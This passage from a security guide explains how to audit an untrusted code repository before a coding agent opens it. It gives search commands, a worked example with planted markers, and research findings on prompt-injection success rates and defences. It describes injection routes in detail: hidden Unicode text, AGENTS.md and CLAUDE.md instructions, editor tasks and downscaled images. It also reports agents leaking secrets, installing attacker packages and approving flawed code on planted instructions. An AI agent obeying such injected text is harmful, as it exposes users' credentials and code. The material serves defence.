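The researchers still found the attacks because each filtering step raised the share of attacks among the remaining items. Limiting the search to items with hidden text raised that share from 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 114,000. The two models and the template check then raised it to 1 in 122, leaving 5,251 items, few enough for people to read. However, each filter can also discard a real attack.

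A platform that scans every public project can also use alarms to decide which projects people should review. It shouldn't block projects or accuse their owners based on an alarm alone, because nearly all the flagged projects would be harmless.

#### Checking one suspicious repository

A repository from an unknown recruiter is more likely to be malicious. The chance is perhaps 1 in 100, but that figure is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how many such projects are malicious. If it is roughly right, two in five alarms from even a detector like SkillGate would be correct, and a developer checking one repository can read the flagged passage in a few minutes.

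A repository with more files is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, and its errors are independent, a harmless repository with 1,000 files has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Holzbauer and colleagues found this effect in one skill marketplace, where scanners flagged 19% of the skills but 46% of the repositories had at least one flagged skill. One alarm in a large project therefore justifies reading the flagged passage but not rejecting the whole project.

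A scan that raises no alarm is harder to interpret. A clean result from the imaginary scanner would lower the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,900. If the scanner caught only half of all attacks, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 200. With PIGuard's results on AgentDojo, it would hardly change. These figures apply only to the content the scanner examined, so a clean result is no evidence about a picture or settings file it skipped.

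## Auditing a repository before an agent opens it

Before a coding agent opens a project, an auditor looks for reasons not to open it or for parts to remove first. The audit can't certify that the project is safe because, as Datadog Security Labs points out, an attacker can succeed with a single hiding place that the auditor misses.

An auditor wants to know what text the agent will receive and which programs could start when the project opens. A code reviewer judges whether a change is correct and worth keeping, usually reads the changed lines on a rendered page, and tends to skip pictures, lock files and editor settings. A malware scanner compares files with known malicious programs or looks for suspicious behaviour. It has little evidence to use when the payload is an English sentence, or when the harmful command isn't in the repository, as in 0DIN's demonstration.

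The commands below use Git and ripgrep, a program that searches text files, in a Unix-style shell. None of them runs the project's own code. Options change between versions, so the current manuals are worth checking.

### Getting a copy and fixing the revision

The audit belongs in a disposable environment, since the programs that download and display files can have flaws too. These commands download a project from a hosting site, where ADDRESS is its web address:

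```
git config --global safe.bareRepository explicit
git clone --no-checkout -c core.symlinks=false ADDRESS audit
cd audit
git rev-parse HEAD
git ls-tree -r -l HEAD
```

Git's documentation calls it "generally safe" to clone an untrusted remote repository and inspect it, but warns against running any Git command in a folder whose `.git` directory came from an untrusted source.

The first command changes a setting to protect against bare repositories that an attacker can store inside an ordinary project. Git reads this setting only from places the user controls, so the project can't switch it off. With `--no-checkout`, Git downloads the history without writing the project's files yet. The `core.symlinks` setting makes Git write each symbolic link (a file that points to another path) as a small text file containing that path, so programs can't follow the link out of the project.

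For a project that arrives as an archive, King (2020), a Git developer, recommends unpacking it, cloning from the unpacked folder and working only in the clone. The `git clone` command takes the folder's name in place of the repository's address. Adding `--no-local` makes Git transfer the history as it would over a network, instead of copying the sender's data files directly. Git requires this option if the folder belongs to another user. The clone contains only what the sender committed, so auditing it does not cover everything an agent could find in the original folder.

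A plain clone also leaves out submodules, which are other repositories that a project includes by reference. Each one needs its own audit. Hooks that run during a clone have featured in many vulnerabilities involving submodules, according to Git's *clone* commit message of March 2024. Git's developers blocked such hooks, but Schindelin withdrew the protection in a later commit, also titled *clone*, because it broke Git LFS, an extension for large files that installs its own hooks while cloning. A fresh clone is therefore safer than a copied folder but still carries risk, and the audit environment is safer without Git LFS.

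The fourth command prints the commit ID, a long code that Git calculates from the files and their history. The ID always refers to the same files, whereas a branch name such as `main` may refer to different files tomorrow. Datadog advises inspecting the exact revision that will run. Anything the setup downloads from outside Git, such as packages or web pages, can still change even if the ID stays the same.

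### Listing every file

The last command lists every file in that revision with its size, including files whose names begin with a dot, which many file browsers hide. Each line starts with a code for the kind of entry:

| Code | Kind of entry | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100644 | Ordinary file | Whether its type and size fit its name |
| 100755 | Executable file | What starts it |
| 120000 | Symbolic link | Whether it leads outside the project |
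| 160000 | Submodule | Which repository it refers to |

Symbolic links are worth checking because an agent may write through them. AI Agent Store (2026) summarises a disclosure by the security company Wiz, published on 8 July, in which links in a malicious repository led several coding assistants to write to files outside the project, including one that controls who can log in to the machine remotely. The user had apparently approved an edit to a project file. Links between project files are common, but a link to the user's home folder is a good reason to stop.

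Compiled programs and other binary files are hard to audit, so the auditor should remove any that the task doesn't need. The auditor should also remove any file called `git.exe` and any folder containing `HEAD`, `config` and `objects`, which are the parts of a bare repository. By default, Git prints unusual characters in file names as backslash codes, so invisible or foreign letters are easy to spot in its output.

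The list contains only names and sizes. A harmless name can belong to a malicious script, so the remaining steps look inside the files. They need the files on disk, which this command provides, with the recorded ID in place of COMMIT:

```
git checkout --detach COMMIT
```

### Searching for hidden text

By default, ripgrep skips hidden files, binary files and anything on the project's ignore lists. According to ripgrep's *User Guide*, these lists are in `.gitignore`, `.ignore` and `.rgignore` files. A repository can supply all three, so its owner can influence what an ordinary search leaves out. The option `-uuu` switches the filtering off:

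```
rg -uuu -l -g '!.git' '[\p{Cf}\x{FE00}-\x{FE0F}\x{E0100}-\x{E01EF}\x{115F}\x{1160}\x{2800}\x{3164}\x{FFA0}]' .
```

`\p{Cf}` matches Unicode's format characters, which include tags, the common zero-width characters and the bidirectional controls. The rest of the pattern matches variation selectors and several blank characters that Unicode puts in other categories.

With `-l`, ripgrep prints only the names of matching files. This is safer than printing their contents. The manual page, *RG(1)*, warns that codes in a binary file can change how the terminal behaves. The auditor can then open each file in an editor that marks invisible characters, or view its bytes in hex.

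Most matches will be emoji, Persian or Arabic text, or image files whose bytes match by chance. No list of invisible characters is complete. This one omits the backspace, for example, because nearly every binary file contains that byte, and it doesn't cover look-alike letters.

A second search looks for HTML comments and the usual signs of hidden styling:

```
rg -uuu -n -i -g '!.git' -e '<!--' -e 'display:\s*none' \
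  -e 'font-size:\s*0' -e '\\color\{white\}' . | cat -v
```

`cat -v` converts control codes to visible characters before they reach the terminal. A comment can run over many lines, so the auditor should read from each match to the end of the comment. Markdown has other constructs that GitHub doesn't display, such as an unused link definition. A README is usually short enough to read raw in full, which also reveals these.

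Neither search includes phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In the census, searching for such phrases mostly found people discussing attacks. Google had the same problem when it scanned web pages, where many of its matches were research papers, teaching material and security articles.

Both searches can miss text that ripgrep doesn't decode. The manual says ripgrep recognises UTF-16 only if the file begins with a byte-order mark. It can search some compressed files with `-z`, but it doesn't treat an archive as a folder of files. PDFs must be converted to text first.

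#### The census authors' scanner

Nakibly and Babo released the program from their census as ipi-scan. Its first stage runs on the user's own machine and searches for hidden text as the census did. It ignores hidden passages shorter than four characters and text inside code blocks, which GitHub displays. Later stages send the remaining text to language models.

The tool is useful for checking a project's README and for maintainers who want to list the hidden text in their issues and pull requests. It has the same blind spots as the census, including visible text, instruction files and settings, so a clean result is evidence about only one kind of hiding.

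The authors published ipi-scan alongside data that contain live attack text, which they warn against giving to an agent that can act. Auditors should therefore install the tool themselves instead of asking a coding agent to clone it and set it up. At least one unrelated scanner has almost the same name, so the link in the paper is the best way to find the right one.

### Reading instruction files and settings

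This command lists the files that common harnesses and editors load, at any depth in the project:

```
git ls-tree -r --name-only HEAD | grep -iE \
  '(agents|claude|gemini|skill|copilot-instructions)[^/]*\.md|(^|["/])\.(claude|codex|cursor|gemini|vscode|devcontainer|mcp)|\.code-workspace'
```

The auditor should read the raw form of each instruction file and every file it imports. Signs of trouble include commands unrelated to the project, orders to do something before all other work, requests to keep quiet about an action, and unfamiliar packages that replace well-known ones. The auditor should also follow references to images and outside pages, and check skills for inline commands marked with an exclamation mark.

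Auditing the settings files means checking what each entry could start. Datadog published a ripgrep search for this that covers the settings of Claude Code, Codex and Visual Studio Code, as well as MCP and development-container files. Its terms include words for hooks, commands, server definitions, automatic tasks and dangerous environment variables. In a large project, it quickly finds the lines most likely to start a program.

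Datadog warns that the results are places to investigate and that an empty result proves nothing, since a setting can use a mechanism that isn't on the list. The command has more specific gaps as well:

| What Datadog's search leaves out | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Folders such as `.claude` below the top of the project, because ripgrep matches that pattern only where the search starts | Write the pattern as `**/.claude/**` |
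| A settings folder that the project's own ignore files exclude | Add `--no-ignore` |
| Cursor's settings | Add `.cursor` to the folders |
| Claude Code's setting for an access-key script and Codex's for a notification program, unless another listed word is on the same line | Read the whole file |

If a project has only a few settings files, reading each one in full is the best remedy for all of these problems. The search is more useful for projects with hundreds of them.

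The auditor should open the file behind each program that a setting names. Some entries are still hard to judge. For example, a setting that starts a database tool from a package registry shows the package's name but none of its code. Removing the entry is usually easier than auditing the package, and an agent that only has to explain the project won't need the tool.

### Viewing the images

The auditor should open every image at full size and at the size the model will receive. The model provider's documentation may give the maximum size. If it doesn't give the resizing method, the auditor can make small copies with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing and check each one. Raising the contrast makes faint text easier to see. Searching the text files for an image's name shows whether they contain instructions for the agent to open it.

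This step can't detect pixel changes that contain no words, and the auditor's copies of the images may differ from the harness's. It is also slow in a project with hundreds of images. An agent fixing a calculation seldom needs any of them, so the auditor can delete those the task doesn't require and look only at the rest.

### Tracing setup commands, lock files and downloads

The auditor traces the setup from the commands in the README and instruction files, opening each script they run and continuing until every path ends in a familiar program or a download. The auditor also traces package files this way, because some package managers run scripts automatically during installation. On a valuable machine, the agent shouldn't run any step that executes whatever a server returns.

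Lock files can have thousands of lines, and Trail of Bits observes that programmers hardly ever check each address in them. An auditor can reduce the job to a short list of servers:

```
rg -uuu -oIN -g '!.git' 'https?://[\w.:@-]+' . | sort | uniq -c
```

The output lists each server's name and how often it occurs. In a JavaScript project, one registry may appear thousands of times and an unknown server once. Its name may come from a link in the documentation, so the next step is to search for the name and see which file contains it.

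The list leaves out addresses that a program builds while running, lookups like the DNS query in 0DIN's demonstration, and packages that a file names without an address. It also shows only where a package comes from, not what it contains.

### Removing and recording

Deleting a file from the working folder leaves the old version in Git's history, where an agent can read it while investigating how the code has changed. Commit messages stay there too, and none of the searches above covers them. The simplest solution is to copy the cleaned files to a new folder without `.git` and give the agent that folder. If the agent needs the history, the auditor can keep `.git` but has to read the relevant commit messages first.

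A useful audit record contains the repository's address, the commit ID, the date, the harness and its version, what the auditor removed and why, and any open questions. It lets another person repeat the audit, makes later updates easier to check, and prevents a colleague from restoring a deleted settings file because they think it was lost by accident.

### A worked example

Tidebook is an invented Python program that prints tide times for a harbour. Its author has planted five harmless phrases, "marker one" to "marker five", in places where an attacker could put a payload. The README also contains two innocent items that look suspicious. The auditor doesn't know the phrases in advance. The table shows what the audit turns up and what the two published searches would report on their own, judging by their descriptions:

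| Item | Location | Step that finds it | ipi-scan | Datadog's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker one, in tag characters | `README.md` | Search for unusual characters | Found | Missed |
| Marker two, in a visible request to mention it in every summary | `tests/AGENTS.md` | Reading instruction files | Missed | Missed |
| Marker three, which a task prints when the folder opens | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Reading settings | Missed | Found |
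| Marker four, legible only in a shrunken copy | `docs/harbour.png` | Viewing images at the model's size | Missed | Missed |
| Marker five, in a text that the setup script downloads and prints | The author's server | None | Missed | Missed |
| A Persian sentence with zero-width non-joiners | `README.md` | Search for unusual characters | False alarm | No alarm |
| A sample HTML comment in a code block | `README.md` | Search for hidden comments | No alarm | No alarm |

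The character search lists `README.md` and perhaps, by chance, the picture. In an editor that marks invisible characters, the auditor sees two groups of them in the README. The first follows an English sentence and decodes to "marker one", so the auditor deletes those characters. The second is inside Persian words, where the non-joiner is part of normal spelling. The auditor confirms this with a dictionary and leaves the sentence unchanged.

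The comment search also finds a match in the README. This comment is an example in a code block, where GitHub displays it, and the surrounding text explains how Tidebook cleans notes that users submit. It isn't meant to instruct any agent, so it can stay. A scanner that searched for typical attack phrases might well have flagged this passage and missed all five markers.

The list of instruction files includes `tests/AGENTS.md`. An auditor who checked only the top folder would have missed it, and Claude Code or Codex could load it while working on the tests. One line is an instruction to mention marker two in every summary. It is visible and easy to understand but unrelated to testing, so the auditor removes it. The auditor then finds the editor task through the settings list and removes that too.

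The harbour picture shows only a map at full size, but one of the three small copies shows the words "marker four". The project doesn't need the picture to calculate tides, so the auditor deletes it without working out which harness would have produced that copy.

The audit doesn't find marker five because no file in the repository contains it. Tracing the setup commands leads to a line in `scripts/setup.sh` that downloads a text and prints it. The auditor could fetch the text and read the phrase today, but the server could return something else tomorrow. The auditor can make the right decision without the phrase, which is to remove the download from the script or save a copy of the text, and to record that the original script is unsafe to run.

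Finding four of the five markers is not evidence of how many real payloads an audit would catch, because the example has exactly one marker for each of several steps and a real attacker wouldn't arrange a project that way.

### Asking an agent to do the audit

Giving this work to a coding agent can let the attacker's code run. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that this can happen when a user asks Claude Code or Codex to review a hostile codebase with commands approved automatically. The institute reports repeated successes but no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Any appreciable risk is hard to justify, because the audit is meant to keep the project away from an agent that can run commands.

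The researchers also asked the underlying models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whether the source code contained prompt injections, and neither model detected them. The researchers note that the answer depends on the wording and context, but a "no" from a model is weak evidence that the code contains none.

The AI Now Institute recommends against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It gives the same advice for agents whose output feeds into an automated process unchecked or informs security-critical decisions. It doesn't think human approval solves the problem, because tired or hurried people approve too much.

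Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagreed with part of this in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He argues that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems in one process, and that defenders can still use AI if they separate these three. Both positions lead to much the same audit practice. A model without tools can't run the attacker's code, whatever it reads, though the auditor could still believe a wrong answer.

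#### When a model without tools can help

Here, "without tools" means that the model only receives and returns text. It can't run commands, open web pages, read other files or reach the user's accounts. An agent that asks for approval before acting still has tools, and so does a chatbot with web search or connected email unless the user switches those features off. The text given to the model should contain nothing private, and the auditor should check any commands or links in the reply before using them.

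Under these conditions, a model can translate a comment, explain a dense line of shell script, list every server mentioned in a long document, or suggest which passages to read first. The auditor can check each answer against the file. "Is this repository safe?" is a poor question because the auditor has no quick way to confirm a "yes". The auditor can add files to the reading list based on the model's answers but should never remove any for that reason.

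Attackers already try to mislead models that check code for malicious content. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's researchers found scripts with hidden instructions meant to mislead its AI-based detection. The company then tested how such instructions affect language models by adding them to scripts it already knew were malicious.

Nakibly and Babo placed the hidden text between clear markers, removed any forged copies of those markers from the text, and put trusted facts, such as whether the repository's owner had written the text, outside the markers. An auditor can copy these precautions, which make confusion less likely but don't prevent it. An auditor who submits a README should also submit the pages it links to.

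### Auditing again after an update

An audit applies to one revision. When the project changes, the auditor can fetch the new version and list the files that differ, with the recorded ID as OLD and the new one as NEW:

```
git fetch origin
git diff --stat OLD NEW
```

After an update, the auditor needs to repeat the earlier searches only on the changed files, so a small update is quick to check. But a changed script can alter what happens when an unchanged setting runs it, even if that setting is a hook the user approved earlier. The auditor should follow references from settings to scripts, and from changed scripts back to whatever starts them. Merging the update can also bring back parts that the auditor removed, and the record shows which ones to look for.

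Some changes do not appear in the repository's history. A new version of a harness may load files that the old one ignored, as happened when Claude Code began to read `AGENTS.md`. Installing a package can add a hook to the project's settings, so the auditor has to check them again after every installation. The hook may be in a new file that isn't in any commit, so the auditor has to list the files on disk instead of those in Git. The setup may also download something different from what the auditor checked, unless it uses a saved copy or verifies a checksum.

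### How much effort to spend

Kao and colleagues, in the account by Help Net Security, recommend that agents verify instructions in proportion to how sensitive the requested action is. The same principle works for audits. The source affects how likely an attack is, and the machine and its credentials determine how much an attack could cost:

| Situation | Reasonable effort |
|---|---|
| An established project, in a disposable environment | Read the instruction and settings files |
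| An established project, on a work computer | Add the searches for hidden text and trace the setup commands |
| An unfamiliar project, on a work computer | Carry out every step, or move the work to a disposable environment |
| A project from a stranger who asks the user to open it | Carry out every step, and use a disposable environment even if the audit finds nothing |
| Any unfamiliar project, on a machine that holds production credentials | Don't open it there |

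The effort an audit takes also depends on the agent's task. If the agent only has to explain one module, the auditor can copy that module's files to an empty folder and read them. Installing and testing the whole project requires nearly everything in it, including its dependencies, which few people can audit by hand.

A full audit of a large repository may take longer than the task itself. In that case, it is better to spend the time moving the work to an isolated machine, which Datadog recommends even if a quick manual review looks clean. A short audit is still worthwhile if code the agent writes will later leave that machine, because an instruction file can influence the code without escaping the isolation.

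## What protects the user when the audit misses something

If a payload survives the audit, the model may still decline to follow it, a filter may remove it before the model reads it, or the environment may leave it little to damage. These protections work against different payloads:

| Protection | Instruction payload | Execution payload | Malicious tests or build code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Often stops it | No effect | Helps only if the model reads the code before running it |
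| A filter removes content | Stops it if the filter covers that hiding place | No effect, unless the filter also removes settings files | No effect |
| The environment limits the damage | Limits theft and destruction, but not bad advice or bad code | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Even a perfect score on an injection test therefore tells a user nothing about execution payloads.

### How far current models resist injection

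A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Developers publish injection tests in system cards, the reports on a model's behaviour and risks that accompany its release. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment with no added safeguards. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%.

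The number of attempts matters because an attacker can put many different payloads in one repository. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results on a prompt injection benchmark that is not limited to coding. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

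If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, this gives about 3%. The reported 2.0% is lower, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others and attempts on them keep failing. Still, 15 attempts raised the rate tenfold, so a single-attempt figure understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

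According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result applies only to the attacks and settings tested. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) shows how much the setting can matter. It tested coding agents that controlled a robot arm, using three recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Indirect injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, and no model declined a task or asked for confirmation. Although moving a robot arm is very different from editing a repository, the injected instructions were in emails, vendor updates and driver software output, which are similar to material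 a coding agent reads.

Independent tests of coding products also show higher attack success rates than the system cards. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that ordinary indirect injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 30 further cases for each harness, the attack went through the project's instruction file and succeeded 63.3% of the time in Codex and 13.3% in Claude Code. Claude Code was safer but completed fewer of the users' tasks under ordinary injection, 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex.

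Part of the protection comes from the harness. Fu and colleagues tested their malicious error messages on a minimal open-source agent and on two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code. In the minimal agent, the attack succeeded 84.7% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 60% for the same models in the commercial products.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. Attempts to change file permissions or add a fake key for remote login failed every time in both products, while attempts to collect the machine's network address always succeeded. Most of the failed attacks contained obviously security-sensitive commands or paths, so the products may have responded more to the wording than to the action.

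Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, still imported the attacker's package in 31% to 59% of Wang and colleagues' Claude Code tasks, depending on the package. These models are all older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so today's best models probably have lower rates. The rates reported here are more relevant to someone whose harness selects a cheaper model.

### The task, the user's wording and the loaded rules

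In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Codex leaked the planted secret most often when the user asked it to run the project's tests. It warned the user in only 9.4% of those runs, compared with 34.9% when the task was to install and build the project.

Without any extra rules, Codex read the malicious file in 72% of the test runs and 86% of the installation runs. Once it had read the file, the secret leaked in 51.3% of the test runs and 26.4% of the installation runs, so failure to open the file doesn't explain the difference. In one project, Codex examined the package settings before installing anything, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user. When asked to run the same project's tests, it treated a malicious test file as a tool for the task, and kept fixing and rerunning the tests.

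Zhu and colleagues also rewrote each request in three styles, which they based on prompts that developers had posted on social media:

| Style of the request | Secret leaked | Task completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 41.5% |
| Very short, with little detail | 20.5% | 40.5% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 41.8% |

Only the very short style differed from the neutral one by a statistically significant amount. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this. One is that a short request makes the agent explore more and find the malicious file, and the other is that it makes the agent do less and stop before reaching the file.

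The paper's example supports the second explanation. With the neutral request, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands. With the short request, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and never reached the malicious test. Short requests also produced no more safely completed tasks than neutral ones, so shortening requests is not a useful defence.

Security rules did little to prevent leaks. The secret leaked in 22.6% of runs without added guidance, 25.5% with ordinary skills loaded, and 22.3% with both skills and security rules. Adding the rules to the skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness block execution as soon as the agent raises an alert. They also suggest checking test and configuration files before running them.

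The same GPT-5.4 model leaked the secret in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%, but the paper records no completed tasks in its 610 usable runs. This suggests either a measurement error or that Claude Code was safer partly because it did less. The completion figures should be read cautiously anyway, since two tables give 64.3% and 36.8% for what appear to be the same Codex runs.

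All these agents could act without approval. The results don't show how much a person at the prompt would have helped.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested models and defences on live GitHub workflows. They ran eleven attacks against five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tried 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded. Each run used a new repository that the researchers owned and deleted afterwards. Each combination gave the same result in all five of its runs.

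The attacks worked much better through an instruction file than through the text of an issue or pull request. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against some of the models, leaving out one that only runs up costs:

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
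| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Two attacks are too few to show that a model resists malicious instruction files in general. GPT-5.4 resisted both of these but followed most of the `AGENTS.md` attacks in *AutoRedClaw*. Five failed attempts at one attack are also weak evidence, since they are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%.

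One attack didn't need to run a command. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added a `CLAUDE.md` with an instruction to ignore such comparisons because a separate team reviewed them. Claude reported the flaw when the instruction file was absent and approved of the comparison when it was present. A sandbox can't stop this attack, because the harm is that the review leaves out the flaw.

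The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five harmless review tasks to measure what each defence cost:

| Defence | Harmless tasks that still worked | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save GitHub's access token with the downloaded files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
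| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| These three together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The first defence is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, in the step that downloads the repository. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses this step, whether or not the project uses an AI agent.

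Restricting the workflow to trusted authors stopped every attack in the set, but only because the workflow no longer reviewed outsiders' work. The restriction would not stop an attack from an instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

One of the attacks that survived the first three defences runs up the project's bill. A very long pull request description keeps the model working, which costs about $1.11 per request if the model complies and $0.32 if it refuses.

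### Filtering all hidden text or only outsiders' text

Removing HTML comments stopped every attack that had worked in the census replay, but it also removes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend that projects remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep what members and the project's own bots write.

An author filter can use GitHub's labels for each author's relationship to a project, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. Owners, members and collaborators wrote 1,135 of the 1,519 coordination notes in the census. Another 299 came from accounts labeled only "contributor", which the researchers confirmed belonged to project leads. A filter that accepted only the three stronger labels would have deleted those 299 notes, but one that also accepted every contributor would admit notes from anyone who had previously had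 a change accepted.

Templates cause a similar problem, because a project's own hidden note appears under the name of the outsider who used the template. The filter has to check whether hidden text came from the template before deleting it.

The filter should also take the author's identity from GitHub's records and never from the text, since anyone can type a maintainer's name in a comment. This check doesn't help if someone has taken over the maintainer's account.

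An author filter would have removed 30 of the 43 attacks in the census. Repository owners' accounts posted the other 13, including the eleven bait issues from a single account. The owner is a trusted author for the project's own agents, but is unknown to outside users whose agents visit the repository.

Whether to filter hidden notes by author or remove them all depends on whose agent is reading. A project has notes it wants to keep and can check who wrote them, so filtering by author suits it. A visitor has no trusted authors in an unknown repository and rarely needs its hidden notes, so removing all of them is safer. The visitor loses some useful text this way. For example, many hidden notes are instructions for agents to leave part of a pull request for a person to write, which a visitor who later contributes should know.

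Neither policy affects visible instructions. Removing every Markdown file also removes real documentation, and it misses instructions in other formats. Gemini CLI, for example, loads custom commands from TOML files. Isbarov and colleagues did not test TOML files as an attack route, but they warn that harnesses load more kinds of instruction files as they gain features.

### Isolation and what it costs

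Of the three protections, only isolation still works after malicious code has started. Each part of it makes the agent less useful:

| Measure | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No valuable credentials | Theft of keys to other services | Private packages, deployment and tests that use real accounts |
| Restricted network | Sending data out and fetching new commands | Installing packages and reading outside documentation, unless the user allows those servers |
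| Read-only source | Changes to the project's files, including new hooks | Fixing code in place |
| Project settings disabled | Programs started by hooks, tasks and MCP servers | The team's own tools and checks |
| Narrow tokens | Use of the agent's access for unrelated actions | Some automation, because a person or another job has to finish the work |
| Human approval for consequential actions | Publishing, merging or spending without the user's knowledge | Unattended work |

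Credentials can be in unexpected places. In the GitHub workflows, the download step wrote an access token into `.git/config`. Gemini CLI did not pass its model key to the commands it started, but an injected command recovered the key from the parent process. An agent in a disposable environment usually needs a model key too, so the user should create a separate one with a spending limit and revoke it afterwards.

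Most agents have to reach a model provider, so the user usually can't switch the network off entirely. The user can download the project's dependencies first, with no credentials present, and then allow only the provider's address. Any other permitted service may give an agent a way to send out stolen data. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, the workflow's network rules blocked direct transfers to an outside server, but an agent could still put a stolen token in a public review comment.

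An agent with read-only access to the source can explain a project but can't repair it. The user can give the agent a writable copy for repairs and take only the resulting changes out of the environment. The user needs to review those changes before running them anywhere valuable, since a poisoned instruction file may have influenced them.

Disabling project settings has to include the settings that Git reads, because those can take effect before the trust prompt. An environment that has never held anything valuable still protects a user who overlooks one of these settings.

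An agent with a narrow job can do it with a token that grants few permissions. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that sorts issues needs to read issues and add labels, but not to push code or merge pull requests. They also advise projects never to open a security gate on a model's verdict alone, because an attacker may have influenced it.

Human approval works best when it is reserved for a few actions with serious effects, because people approve routine prompts too readily. It also adds little if it comes at the wrong moment. For example, GitHub can require a maintainer's permission before a workflow runs on an outsider's pull request. This prevents the attack only if the maintainer refuses. Once permission is granted, the agent starts with the same powers and the same malicious text. A separate approval before the agent merges or publishes anything would give the maintainer a second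 chance to stop the attack.

### A container defined by the untrusted repository

A development container may not fully isolate an unfamiliar repository, because the repository may supply the container's definition. An `initializeCommand` in that definition runs outside the container, on the host machine that holds the source files.

It can also run again when the container restarts, so a project update could add a host command to a container the user has had for weeks.

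Deleting that one line isn't enough, because the same file can also mount host folders in the container, request extra privileges for it, or refer to other files that do these things. Some editors pass the user's Git credentials into the container even if the project doesn't request them. New versions of the format may add more ways to reach the host, so an auditor should check every entry against the current specification.

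It is safer to write a new definition outside the repository, with no host commands, shared personal folders or forwarded credentials. The user can read the project's list of compilers and tools, then copy it. This takes some work, and the project may not build until the user has found every missing tool.

If the project is too complicated for that, the user can put the whole repository in a disposable virtual machine and let the editor build the container there. The `initializeCommand` then runs on the virtual machine, which should contain no personal files or keys. The editor's connection to that machine must not forward credentials either.
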